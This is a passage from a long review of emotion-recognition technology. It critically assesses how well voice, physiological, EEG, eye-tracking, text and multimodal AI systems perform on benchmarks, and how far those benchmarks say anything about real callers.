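Six systems took the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first with 44.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 came last with 27.9%. The average was 35.1%, where guessing would give 14.3%. With 280 clips the best score has a margin of error of about six points either way. The averages conceal large differences between emotions:

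| Performed emotion | Recall, six systems together | Precision, six systems together |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 76% | 24% |
| Happy | 41% | 40% |
| Angry | 38% | 62% |
| Sad | 38% | 37% |
| Disgusted | 22% | 41% |
| Fearful | 15% | 78% |
| Surprised | 15% | 36% |

The systems answered "neutral" 45% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral. In 240 attempts at fearful clips, they answered "neutral" 113 times and recognised the fear 36 times. Gemini did best on fear, recognising it in 13 of the 40 fearful clips. Hume AI's speech system recognised it in none, though the researchers had to translate its labels into the benchmark's seven.

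Debaupte and colleagues also checked whether the systems got the valence right, merging anger, disgust, fear and sadness into "negative" and leaving out surprise. Gemini scored 66.2% and the average was 49.2%. They conclude that valence is easier to recognise than specific emotions. The conclusion is doubtful, because two-thirds of the remaining clips were negative, so a system that always answered "negative" would have scored 66.7%. Valence seems to be as hard to hear as the older results suggested when the words don't reveal it.

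### A spine clinic in Shenzhen

All of these tests use podcasts or performances. For *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) recorded real appointments at a hospital in Shenzhen with a microphone on the clinician's lapel. They took one clip of Mandarin speech from each of 65 people (31 patients and 34 family members). Up to six trained annotators labelled each clip, and their agreement was low.

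The annotators' consensus was "neutral" for 38 of the 65 clips, or 58.5%. The researchers ran three open-source systems. SenseVoice and FunASR gave identical answers throughout and were right 61.5% of the time, two clips better than always answering "neutral". The third system, emotion2vec+, was right 55.4% of the time, which is worse than always answering "neutral".

No system recognised any of the five fearful, three angry or four surprised clips. One system recognised one of the nine sad clips, and the others recognised none. There are far too few clips to estimate recall for any single emotion, but every system missed at least 20 of the 21, which is hard to attribute to chance.

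The study also shows how easily a metric can hide such a failure. Only three of the 65 clips were angry, so a system that never detects anger is still right about anger in the other 62, or 95%. SenseVoice scored 87% when Yeung and colleagues averaged this kind of accuracy over the six emotions, but the same output scored 25% when they counted correct answers and gave rare emotions more weight.

The study offers several explanations for the failures but can't separate their effects. People with chronic pain often speak to doctors in a flat, controlled voice, and software trained on actors may treat a flat voice as a calm one. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, which can make pitch a less reliable cue to emotion, although all three systems were designed to handle Mandarin. Noise reduction may have removed faint cues. The recordings were intended for educational videos on social media,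 and people who know that may well hide their feelings.

### What a voice system can be used for

In these studies, the systems miss emotion much more often than they detect emotion that isn't there, which permits some uses. A bank could sort its recorded calls so that a supervisor listens first to those the software marks as angry, provided that nobody treats the unmarked calls as happy. It could also compare average arousal over thousands of calls before and after a change to its refund policy. Errors that stay constant largely cancel out in such a comparison, though a new phone system or a different mix of callers would make it unreliable.

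The audit also suggests a use for systems that learn a particular person's voice. A high score on familiar speakers is a misleading forecast of performance on strangers, but it may be a fair guide for a device that serves one household. Labelled recordings from that household would be hard to get, though, because few customers would be willing to record every emotion, as actors do, to set up a device.

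The software is less reliable for decisions about individuals. If 100 callers in 10,000 were frightened, software with the error rates for fear in VocalAffectBench would find 15 of them, miss 85 and raise about 69 false alerts. Its precision would be about 18%, down from 78% on the benchmark. A human could easily check 84 alerts, so the list might still be useful, but an automatic response to all 84 would mostly go to callers who were not frightened.

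The missed calls matter more for safety than the false alerts. Debaupte and colleagues advise companies to treat a system's output as one uncertain signal among several and to test it on their own calls first. A "neutral" label deserves particular suspicion. If 1% of callers are frightened and the rest are neutral, the benchmark's error rates imply that a caller the software labels "neutral" still has about a 0.6% chance of being frightened.

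## Reading emotion from heart, skin, brain and eyes

The bank's caller can keep her voice flat, but she has much less control over her heart and sweat glands. If she wears a smartwatch, it might pick up a reaction that isn't audible in her voice. Bodily signals respond to emotion, but also to climbing stairs, coffee and warm rooms, and very different emotions can produce much the same reaction.

### What the sensors measure

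Most of these signals come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, glands and blood vessels without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch calms the body and saves energy.

Skin conductance is how easily a small current passes between two electrodes on the skin. Sweat conducts electricity well, so the reading rises when the sympathetic nervous system activates the sweat glands.

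Heart rate is harder to interpret because both branches act on the heart. It can rise because the sympathetic branch has become more active or because the parasympathetic branch has become less so. Heart rate variability, which is how much the time between beats changes, helps to separate the two. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences:

$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(R_{i+1}-R_i)^2}$$

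Here $R_i$ is the $i$-th interval between beats and $N$ is the number of intervals. For example, intervals of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds differ by 50 and then 60, so the RMSSD is about 55 milliseconds. Higher values generally mean a stronger parasympathetic influence. The heart speeds up slightly on each in-breath, so researchers often add a chest sensor that records breathing rate and depth.

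An electroencephalogram (EEG) records tiny voltages on the scalp, which come from the combined activity of many brain cells. Blinks and jaw movements produce voltages too, and researchers have to filter them out.

An eye tracker uses a camera to measure where someone looks and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with arousal, but they also widen when the room gets darker.

### From a wristband to a label

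Suppose the caller's wristband measures skin conductance four times a second. The software first has to discard false readings, such as those from a slipped strap. People can train it to recognise these. *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration* (2026), a study of wrist sensors, uses 74.5 hours of recordings from 43 people in which experts marked every sample as clean or faulty.

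The software then cuts the signal into windows. In the same study, each window lasts 60 seconds (240 readings), and the next one starts between a quarter of a second and a minute later. With the shortest step, neighbouring windows share 239 of their 240 readings, so splitting the windows at random puts near-copies in both the training and test data. This is the kind of leakage that inflates scores in emotion recognition from voices.

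Researchers reduce each time window of the signal to a short list of features. For skin conductance, many separate the slowly drifting level from the brief responses on top of it, then count and measure those responses.

People's resting levels differ widely, so the software ideally compares each person with herself:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{person}}}{\sigma_{\text{person}}}$$

The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of a person's own earlier readings. In a made-up example, a reading of 3.5 is high for a woman who averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 ($z = 3$), while a reading of 7.5 is slightly low for a man who averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1 ($z = -0.5$). Without the baseline, the software would rate him as far more aroused than her.

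Finally, a classifier turns the features into a label. The labels often come from WESAD, a dataset that *From Stress to Affect* (2026) describes. Its 15 volunteers, 12 of them men, wore a wristband and a chest sensor while they rested, took a social stress test and watched comedy clips. The three labels, baseline, stress and amusement, record what the volunteers were doing, and only indirectly what they felt. The stress test involves public speaking and mental arithmetic, and people breathe differently when they talk, so a classifier may partly learn to detect talking rather than stress.

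### Why sweat cannot tell fear from excitement

The sympathetic branch activates the sweat glands when the body gets ready to act, whether to flee from a dog or board a rollercoaster. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled laboratory studies that provoked an emotion and measured the body's reaction. Brief skin conductance responses rose by 0.45 standard deviations for anger and sadness, 0.48 for disgust, 0.50 for happiness and 0.61 for fear, compared with 0.15 for neutral material. The differences between the five emotions are well within the margins of error; the 95% confidence interval for happiness, for example, runs from 0.12 to 0.89.

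A fall in skin conductance doesn't reveal valence either. Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, found falls in only a few states, including pleasant ones such as relief and contentment, but also some kinds of sadness. In all of these, there is little left to do about the situation.

Adding heart rate does not solve the problem. In *Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli*, Bos, Jentgens and colleagues (2013) found that neither skin conductance nor heart rate separated negative film clips from positive ones. The startle reflex to a sudden noise did, but that test is impractical for a bank to use on its customers. In *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2019) found that heart rate was lower during amusing videos than during angry, fearful or neutral ones, which did not differ significantly from each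 other.

### Do emotions have bodily fingerprints?

No single measure identifies an emotion, but a combination might. If each emotion prepares the body for a different task, as basic emotion theorists think, then each should have its own pattern of heart, blood vessel, sweat gland and lung activity. The theory of constructed emotion predicts no distinct pattern for each emotion, because people do different things when they are angry, for example, and the body has to support whatever they do.

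Kreibig's review of 134 publications supports a qualified version of the first view. She found that bodily responses were considerably specific to each emotion, provided that one distinguishes subtypes of an emotion. Heart rate rose in disgust at contamination but fell in disgust at mutilation, and it rose in sadness with crying but fell in sadness without. Fear and anger looked similar on many measures, but the blood vessels' resistance to blood flow rose in anger and fell in fear. Kreibig recorded only the direction of each change, not its size, and called many of her conclusions tentative because few studies had measured some of the signals.

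Siegel, Barrett and colleagues analysed 202 studies with 8,443 participants and came to the opposite conclusion. They had enough data on 35 pairings of a bodily measure with an emotion or neutral material. The measure changed reliably from baseline in 22 of them, but none of the changes was specific to one emotion. Results also varied considerably between studies of the same emotion, and the method of provoking it, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of that variation.

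They also trained a classifier to choose among five emotions and neutral, based on whole patterns of bodily change. It was right in 76 of 241 cases (31.5%), but 75 of the cases were anger, so always answering "anger" would have been right 75 times. Its average recall over the six categories was about 25%, compared with 17% for guessing. These patterns may contain some information about emotion, but not much.

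This is strong evidence against a simple fingerprint for each emotion, though it doesn't refute Kreibig's narrower claim. Siegel and colleagues pooled all kinds of sadness and all kinds of disgust, so opposite reactions could cancel out. Only one study in their analysis, with 48 participants, measured blood vessel resistance in fear, which is too little to test the contrast between fear and anger. Their classifier used study averages rather than individual people's reactions, and they had to estimate more than half of the values because most studies recorded only a few signals.

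Neither side offers much support for reading emotion with a wristband. Kreibig criticises researchers for relying too much on heart rate and skin conductance, which she calls "convenience measures" and which are what a wristband records. Measuring the patterns that she thinks distinguish emotions takes more equipment, and someone would also have to specify which kind of sadness the system should look for.

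### New people and new videos

Emotion detectors that use bodily signals, like those that use voices, are less accurate on people who weren't in their training data. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which accuracy differed by 21.6 percentage points between a test that shared people with the training data and one that didn't, with the same data, features and classifier. Person-independent tests are now standard in skin conductance research, but less so in EEG research. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that 35.7% of the experiments it reviewed trained and tested on the same people.

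Results on new people vary greatly between collections. *DeepFeature* (2025) reports an AUROC of 80.1 on WESAD and 55.3 on another collection, SEN. AUROC is the percentage of the time that a system ranks a random example of a state above a random example of something else, so guessing gives 50. The method was therefore useful on WESAD but barely better than chance on SEN, although it beat every competing method on both.

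EEG results look better. *HEDN* (2025) reports 79.4% accuracy on people not in its training data for the four emotions in SEED-IV, where guessing would give 25%. Other researchers have reported as much as 97.7% on the original SEED collection, in which 15 people watched positive, neutral and negative film clips.

*How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) suggests that part of this success comes from recognising the clip rather than the emotion. In SEED, everyone who watches a given clip gets the same emotion label, whatever they felt, and the new person in the test watches the same clips as the people in the training data. A system that can tell from the EEG which clip is playing can therefore give the right label without detecting any emotion.

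The researchers checked whether three published systems carried this information. They tested two of them on SEED, where a simple classifier using the systems' internal representations picked the correct clip out of 15 more than 40% of the time. Guessing would be right 7% of the time, and knowing only the emotion would raise that to 20%.

They then tested the systems on new people watching new clips. Two systems have results on both SEED and FACED, and the third, MSHCL, only on FACED. Accuracy fell in every case, by 2 to 44 points after a correction for quirks of the test, which they obtained by shuffling the training labels to make them meaningless. The results below are for telling positive from negative clips in FACED, a collection with 123 people.

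| System | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

Even with meaningless labels, the systems score about 60% rather than 50%, because each of them keeps whichever stage of its training does best on the test people. On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with meaningless labels as with real ones. DAEST had looked like the best of the three. MSHCL kept a lead of nearly 16 points, so EEG probably does carry some information about valence that transfers to new people and new clips. (All three systems had seen every clip during an earlier stage of training, so the true losses may be larger.)

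Collections with self-report labels, such as DEAP, avoid this shortcut. DEAP contains recordings of 32 people watching music videos. But Xu and Plataniotis cite a study in which accuracy on DEAP ranged from roughly 50% to 90% depending only on how the researchers divided the data. Training on one collection and testing on another is harder still. *Towards Practical Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports results for an existing method that distinguished positive from negative emotion with 53.6% accuracy when trained on SEED and tested on DEAP, and 59.6% the other way round. Some loss is unsurprising because the two collections use different electrodes and kinds of label, but recordings from a customer at home would also differ from both.

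### What the eyes add

Seikavandi, Fimland and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection*, tried to predict both the emotions people perceive in others and the emotions they feel themselves. They tracked the eyes of 73 people who watched 84 short clips of actors performing emotions. After each clip, viewers rated the valence and arousal of the emotion they perceived and of their own feelings. The researchers grouped each rating as low, medium or high.

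The full system predicted perceived valence with a macro-F1 of 0.77 and felt valence with 0.58, but its inputs make these figures less impressive. Besides pupil size and eye movements, the system received the viewer's personality questionnaire scores, the light and temperature in the room, and the emotion the actor had been told to perform.

| Input | Macro-F1, perceived valence | Macro-F1, felt valence |
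|---|---|---|
| Eyes and room conditions | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| The same, plus personality | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Actor's assigned emotion alone | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Everything | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33, so eye data alone was almost no help. Most of the predictive power came from knowing the emotion assigned to the actor. That emotion closely matches what the actor seemed to be expressing but is a poorer guide to how a viewer felt about it, which explains why perceived emotion was easier to predict. Software used outside the laboratory would not have this information.

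Personality scores helped more with felt arousal, raising the macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.52 without any information about the actor. But the test was not strictly person-independent. A system can identify a viewer from her personality scores and then use what it has learned about her usual ratings. Seikavandi and colleagues added random noise to the scores to discourage this, but only a test on new viewers could rule it out.

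### Outside the laboratory

It is also harder to establish how stressed someone is in real life. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) uses recordings of 10 drivers in Tunisia over 13 sessions. Each session began with half an hour in a parked car, which counted as unstressed, followed by a drive through the city. An observer in the back seat rated the driver's stress during the drive. This is more realistic than a speech in a laboratory, but a detector could distinguish the drive from the wait by the effects of steering and vibration rather than stress, and the observer's ratings may reflect the traffic as well as the driver. Thirteen sessions are also too few to establish how accurate a stress detector would be for drivers in general.

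Exercise is the most obvious source of false alarms, since it raises the heart rate and makes people sweat. *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration* (2026) therefore includes data from people who each did an aerobic session, an anaerobic session and a stress session. Software can use a motion sensor to ignore readings taken while the wearer is moving, but her heart may still be racing after she sits down.

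Caffeine and illness are harder to handle because the wristband has no sensor for them. A fever raises the heart rate for days, and the effects of strong coffee can look like mild arousal. Either can also distort a personal baseline, so software that learned the caller's normal readings during a week of flu may later classify her anger as calm. Eye trackers have trouble with glasses, changing light and gradual loss of calibration.

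The recordings also have gaps. Of 36 candidates in the exercise collection, only 26 had readable skin conductance files for all three sessions, although some of the losses came from missing folders rather than faulty sensors. At home, people also let batteries run down and take their watches off to shower. Software that fills such gaps with the wearer's average will report that she is calm when it has no data on her state.

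## Reading emotion from words and from several signals at once

Pulse and tone can reveal that a customer is agitated, and her words can explain why. If she types "The refund will arrive after my rent is due" into her bank's chat window, the bank learns what has happened, why it matters to her and that it is bad news, although she hasn't named an emotion.

### From word lists to language models

The simplest text systems use a list of words that people have rated in advance, and average the ratings of the words in a message. Researchers still use such lists. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *E3mo-Bench*, used one with ratings of 13,915 English words for valence, arousal and dominance. This method takes little computation, and anyone can check how it produced an answer, but it ignores how words combine. It would count "happy" as pleasant even in "I'm not happy". Programmers can write a rule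 for "not", but that wouldn't help with the message about the rent, which has no emotional words.

A trained classifier learns from messages that people have labelled. A simple version gives each word or phrase a weight for each emotion, then adjusts the weights until its predictions fit the labels. It might learn that "three weeks" goes with anger in messages about refunds. More advanced versions start from a neural network already trained on a large amount of text, so they can take word order and context into account. People still have to label many messages, and a classifier trained on refund complaints may do badly on a forum for cancer patients.

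A language model can identify the emotion in a message without labelled examples. The developer gives it the message, perhaps with the earlier conversation, and asks it to choose from a list of emotions. Because the model has learned from a lot of writing about people's lives, it can connect a late refund with unpaid rent, and unpaid rent with worry. Developers can also fine-tune the model on labelled messages.

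Words are especially useful for judging valence, as Jon and colleagues found when they gave their voice system a transcript. Words can also show whether someone is angry with the bank or with herself. But a transcript of "Great, another three weeks" loses the tone that makes it sarcastic, and usually omits the long pause before it. A text system also can't read what a customer leaves out, and someone ashamed of missing her rent may never mention it.

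### What emotional-intelligence tests measure

Tests of "emotional intelligence" often mix three abilities, though a system can be good at one and bad at another. The first is naming the emotion a message expresses, which in the message about the rent is perhaps worry. The second is predicting what a customer would feel, given only a description of the situation. The third is choosing a good response, such as offering to speed up the payment.

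Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, tested how well models predict emotions and choose responses to them. Six models (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) took each of five standard written tests ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

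| Test | Items | Task | Basis for the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | 42 | Say what someone would feel, or what caused a feeling | Appraisal theory |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | 20 | Name the two emotions in a detailed story | Theory and earlier research |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | 44 | Pick the most effective action for someone in difficulty | Experts' judgement |
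| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | 28 | Pick two thoughts to have in a bad moment at work | Strategies classed as adaptive |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | 20 | Pick a response to a colleague's or client's emotion | Conflict-management theory |

In one test item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for what Alfonso most likely feels are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Appraisal theory points to relief, because something bad has ended.

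The human comparison is loose, since it relies on separate groups, mostly students and university staff, with one group of online workers. Still, a gap of 25 points is large. The models may have seen some items in training, because the full item lists of at least three tests are online. But ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests, which is evidence against pure memorisation. Across five studies with 467 participants, its versions were as difficult as the originals, and people's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. (The researchers had first given it the correct answers to any items it got wrong.)

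Even so, a high score on written stories doesn't show that a model can recognise a live person's emotions. In one story, Rachel is at a concert and feels like singing and dancing, her heart beats faster, and she wishes the moment could last forever. The writer has picked out the relevant facts, including some that only Rachel could know. Software analysing a phone call would have to find such facts itself, and the caller might mention none of them. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test has a section on recognising emotion from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use it.

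The tests also reward the most likely or most suitable answer, which may be wrong for a particular person. Scherer and Moors described an imagined case of gossip at a party. Anger was the most common reaction, but only 42.8% of people chose it. A model that answered "anger" could get full marks on a test item and still be wrong about more than half of those people.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions and how to regulate them, which is a form of cognitive empathy.

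### Three ways to combine signals

For a live caller, the obvious remedy is to use her words, voice and face together. The simplest method is to join decisions. One system reads the transcript, another analyses the voice, and the software averages their probabilities:

$$P(y) = w\,P_{\text{voice}}(y) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{text}}(y)$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the voice. Suppose the caller says "That's fine" coldly. The text system gives a 10% chance that she is annoyed, and the voice system gives 60%. With equal weights the average is 35%, which is below 50%, so the software labels her as not annoyed. Changing that label would take a voice weight above 80%, and at that weight the words of other callers would count for little.

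Averaging also discards the most informative part of the evidence, which is that her words and tone don't match. A system that joins features can use the mismatch. It puts the measurements from both signals into one long list and trains a single classifier on it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid [\phi_{\text{text}};\, \phi_{\text{voice}}])$$

Each $\phi$ is the list of numbers extracted from one signal, and the square brackets join the lists end to end. A flexible enough classifier can learn that agreeable words in a flat voice often mean annoyance. But it needs many examples of such combinations, and a longer list makes it easier to memorise coincidences in the training data. Shou and colleagues note that the early methods of both kinds overfitted and modelled interactions between signals poorly.

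Many later systems use attention, which recalculates the weights for each moment instead of fixing them in advance:

$$\alpha_{i \to j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}$$

The network computes a vector $q_i$ for signal $i$ and a vector $k_j$ for each signal it could draw on. The better $q_i$ and $k_j$ match, the larger the weight $\alpha_{i \to j}$, and the weights add up to 1. The network could therefore learn to rely on the voice when the words are short and bland, and on the words when the phone line is bad.

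The third method uses one model for all inputs. A multimodal language model applies attention to words, sound and video together. If a model can't take sound, developers sometimes have a second model describe the recording in writing. This is a weaker substitute, because anything the description leaves out, such as a sigh, is lost.

### Why one test gives 39% and another 70%

Two large benchmarks appear to give conflicting results on how well multimodal models recognise emotion. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) tested 20 models on 6,500 video clips from the test sets of public collections. Its eight tasks include naming emotions in laboratory recordings, everyday scenes and noisy clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best recognition score, 39.3%, although it received no sound. The average score was 29.4%.

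*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 13 tasks. In the current version, Gemini 3.0 Pro scores 70.5 and GPT-5.2, which received no audio, scores 66.5. Guessing would give 25.4.

Gemini 3.0 Pro is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but progress explains only a small part of the difference. Several models took both tests, and all of them scored far higher on EmoBench-M:

| Model | MME-Emotion, recognition | EmoBench-M, average | Difference |
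|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.3 | 62.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.3 | 57.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4 | 52.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.1 | 53.0 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17.4 | 53.7 | 36.3 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 25.1 | 40.6 | 15.5 |
| AffectGPT | 11.9 | 43.9 | 32.0 |

The average difference is about 26 points, compared with 31 between the two headline scores, so the tests themselves account for most of the gap.

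EmoBench-M is easier, partly because six of its 13 tasks offer only two or three answers, such as positive, negative and neutral. Hu and colleagues also kept a clip only if at least two of the three graduate students who reviewed it agreed with its original label. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but it excludes people whose emotions are ambiguous, and a bank's software would still have to deal with them.

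Most EmoBench-M prompts also include the spoken words. One reads, "The person in video says: I think it's really good," and offers neutral, negative and positive as answers. A model could answer this correctly without watching the video. The example prompts for MME-Emotion list the possible labels but include no transcript.

A third of the EmoBench-M score comes from detecting humour, detecting sarcasm and explaining why an audience laughed, which are social skills that don't involve naming an emotion. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 80.0 on this part and would average 65.8 without it. Scores on the remaining tasks also vary a great deal. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored only 14.6% on one that required identifying both the speaker's emotion and their intention, such as consoling or suggesting.

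*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) puts human performance on an earlier version of EmoBench-M at about 73, when the best models reached about 62. The paper is a secondary source for the human score, and the benchmark has changed since. If that score still applies, Gemini 3.0 Pro is within three points of it, although Hu and colleagues still call the gap substantial. Near-human performance on clear clips with a transcript is a real achievement, but it is little evidence that a model can recognise emotion in a caller whose words don't reveal it.

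### Do more signals help?

Models that took sound, video and text often did worse on MME-Emotion than models that took fewer signals. The seven models that took all three averaged 24.6%, compared with 29.5% for the six open models without sound and 36.1% for the two without video. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signals may contain inconsistent clues, or that the models combine them badly.

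These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an extra signal. Qwen2-Audio, which takes no video, scored twice as high as Qwen2.5-Omni on MME-Emotion, but the two were level on EmoBench-M. A general inability to combine signals wouldn't explain a gap on only one of the benchmarks. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same clips with and without each signal. Shi and colleagues came closest to this in the podcast competition, where their system improved when they combined text with sound.

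Sarcasm is a good test of how models handle conflict between words and tone. On EmoBench-M's sarcasm task, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 85.6% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 80.0%, both with sound. GPT-5.2, without sound, scored 73.0%. Hearing the tone may explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash on humour. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash also had sound and scored only 64.8% on sarcasm, slightly below Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 65.6% without it.

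### Good explanations of wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, and used GPT-4o to judge each step. GPT-4o itself scored highest, with 79.8% of its steps judged correct, but it recognised the right emotion only 27.8% of the time. The marking was lenient, since the judge was told to reject only steps that clearly contradicted the clip. Five human experts marked a sample of 373 steps and largely agreed with the judge. So a supervisor who reads a sensible account of furrowed brows and a tense voice can't assume the emotion label that follows is right.

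Zhang and colleagues argue that deeper reasoning improves emotional intelligence, because models that gave more reasoning steps tended to score higher overall. But the reasoning score makes up half of the overall score, so a model that names an emotion without explaining it is bound to score badly overall. HumanOmni gave only the emotion, and its recognition score was the fourth best of the 20 models. EmoBench-M offers a more direct comparison, between two standard models and versions of them that reason at length before answering. The reasoning versions scored lower, by 1.7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

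### Expressed and evoked emotion

E3mo-Bench, a preprint from August 2026, covers somewhat newer models and separates the emotion a person expresses from the emotion a video evokes in its viewers. For example, a film of a storm at sea may frighten people with nobody in it. The benchmark has 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos. Clips with visible faces generally went into the expressed set and the others into the evoked set, so any difference in scores between the two sets may come partly from differences in the clips.

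GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the test without sound. On questions about expressed emotion in a single clip, GPT-5.4 answered 70% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 67%, where guessing would give 40%. Both scored slightly lower on evoked emotion, at 67% and 63%. On questions that compared two clips, none of the 16 models exceeded 55% in either set, where guessing would also give 40%. This is discouraging for uses that depend on detecting change, such as a bank checking whether a customer has become more upset in the last ten minutes.

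In another task, the models described the emotions in their own words. Gao and colleagues scored the answers partly by looking up each emotion in the word list and measuring how far it lay from the reference answers. Answers close to the reference earned partial credit, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 53% for expressed emotion and 62% for evoked emotion. It had helped to draft the reference labels, which people then checked, so it may have had an advantage in choosing similar words.

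Combining the decisions of separate models can still help. Gao and colleagues had five smaller models vote on which of two clips ranked higher in valence, arousal or dominance, giving more weight to the models that had agreed better with people, and then turned the votes into scores for each clip. On every scale except expressed valence, the combined scores matched human ratings better than any of the five models did alone. For expressed dominance, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.53 for the best single model.

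## Whether readings match what people feel and hold across cultures

Most of the scores so far compare a system's answers with what observers said about a recording. A bank that monitors its calls usually wants to know how the caller feels, which observers may get wrong. Its callers may also express themselves differently from the people in the training data, or come from a culture where the same expression means something else.

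### How annotators vote

Researchers usually play each clip to several people, who each pick an emotion from a fixed list. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) describes two common ways to turn their votes into one label. Under the majority rule, an emotion needs more than half of the votes, while under the plurality rule it only needs more votes than any other emotion. If no emotion meets the rule, researchers typically drop the clip.

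Suppose five people hear the bank's caller say "That's fine". Two choose annoyance, two choose tiredness and one chooses neutral, so neither rule gives a winner. This happened in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, where one clip got two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness. Chou calculated how many votes four English collections lose in this way, counting all votes on dropped clips and the minority votes on the clips that remain.

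| Collection | Clips lost, majority rule | Votes lost, majority rule | Clips lost, plurality rule | Votes lost, plurality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 9% | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| CREMA-D | 36% | 53% | 9% | 41% |
| IEMOCAP | 31% | 49% | 25% | 46% |
| MSP-Podcast | 45% | 60% | 20% | 49% |

The last row allows a rough estimate of how well a human listener would do. The plurality rule keeps 80% of the podcast clips but only 51% of the votes. If each clip has about the same number of votes, about 63% of the votes on the clips it keeps match the label. This estimate is slightly too high, because each person's own vote helped decide the label.

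Dropping disputed clips makes a test easier, as it did in the podcast competition, and keeping only the majority's label hides mixed emotions. In Chou's example, a woman is angry with her boyfriend for arriving more than an hour late, then sees that he has brought her favourite dress as a present. One listener might hear anger and another happiness, and both would be right. But some disagreement is noise from careless or bored annotators, and researchers reduce it by removing people who rarely agree with anyone else.

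An alternative is to keep every clip and train the system to predict the whole spread of votes:

$$L = -\sum_{y} q(y)\,\log P(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the share of annotators who chose emotion $y$, and $P(y)$ is the probability the system gives it. For the bank's caller, the error $L$ is smallest when the system gives 40% to annoyed, 40% to tired and 20% to neutral. Chou found that systems trained on all the clips did better than those trained only on clips where one emotion won the vote. In *Modeling Speech Emotion with Label Variance and Analyzing Performance Across Speakers* (2025), Mitra, Romana and colleagues at Apple also trained on the spread of votes and report better results than earlier systems. A bank could use the spread, for example by having a supervisor listen to calls on which the system predicts that people would disagree.

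The list of options can also distort the labels. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026), online workers watched 36 videos of people building a bird feeder with a robot's help and described the emotions in their own words. They used words such as "focused" and "content", which are missing from the usual lists of basic emotions. A conventional system combining a face classifier with an object detector gave answers more negative in tone than the workers' descriptions.

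Hong and colleagues then asked two versions of Gemini 2.5 to describe the same videos. Gemini's wording was closer to the workers' (average similarity 0.86 and 0.85, against 0.77 for the conventional system), but its tone was not. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two versions were 0.58 and 0.46 more positive than the workers, while the conventional system was 0.43 more negative. The researchers' view that Gemini's positive tone counts in its favour is therefore doubtful. When one version had to choose from a list of seven emotions, its choices were not significantly closer to the workers' descriptions than the face classifier's were.

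### What people say they expressed

Overruling a few annotators would matter less if the majority were usually right about what the person in the recording felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested this with social media posts. They collected 729 posts from the past year, written by 123 people in the United States. The writers ticked every emotion that each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus neutral. Six other people then labelled each post, as did five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

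Three of the six people shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the author on at least two of these. The results below come from a majority vote within each group and are averages over the emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people similar to the author | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
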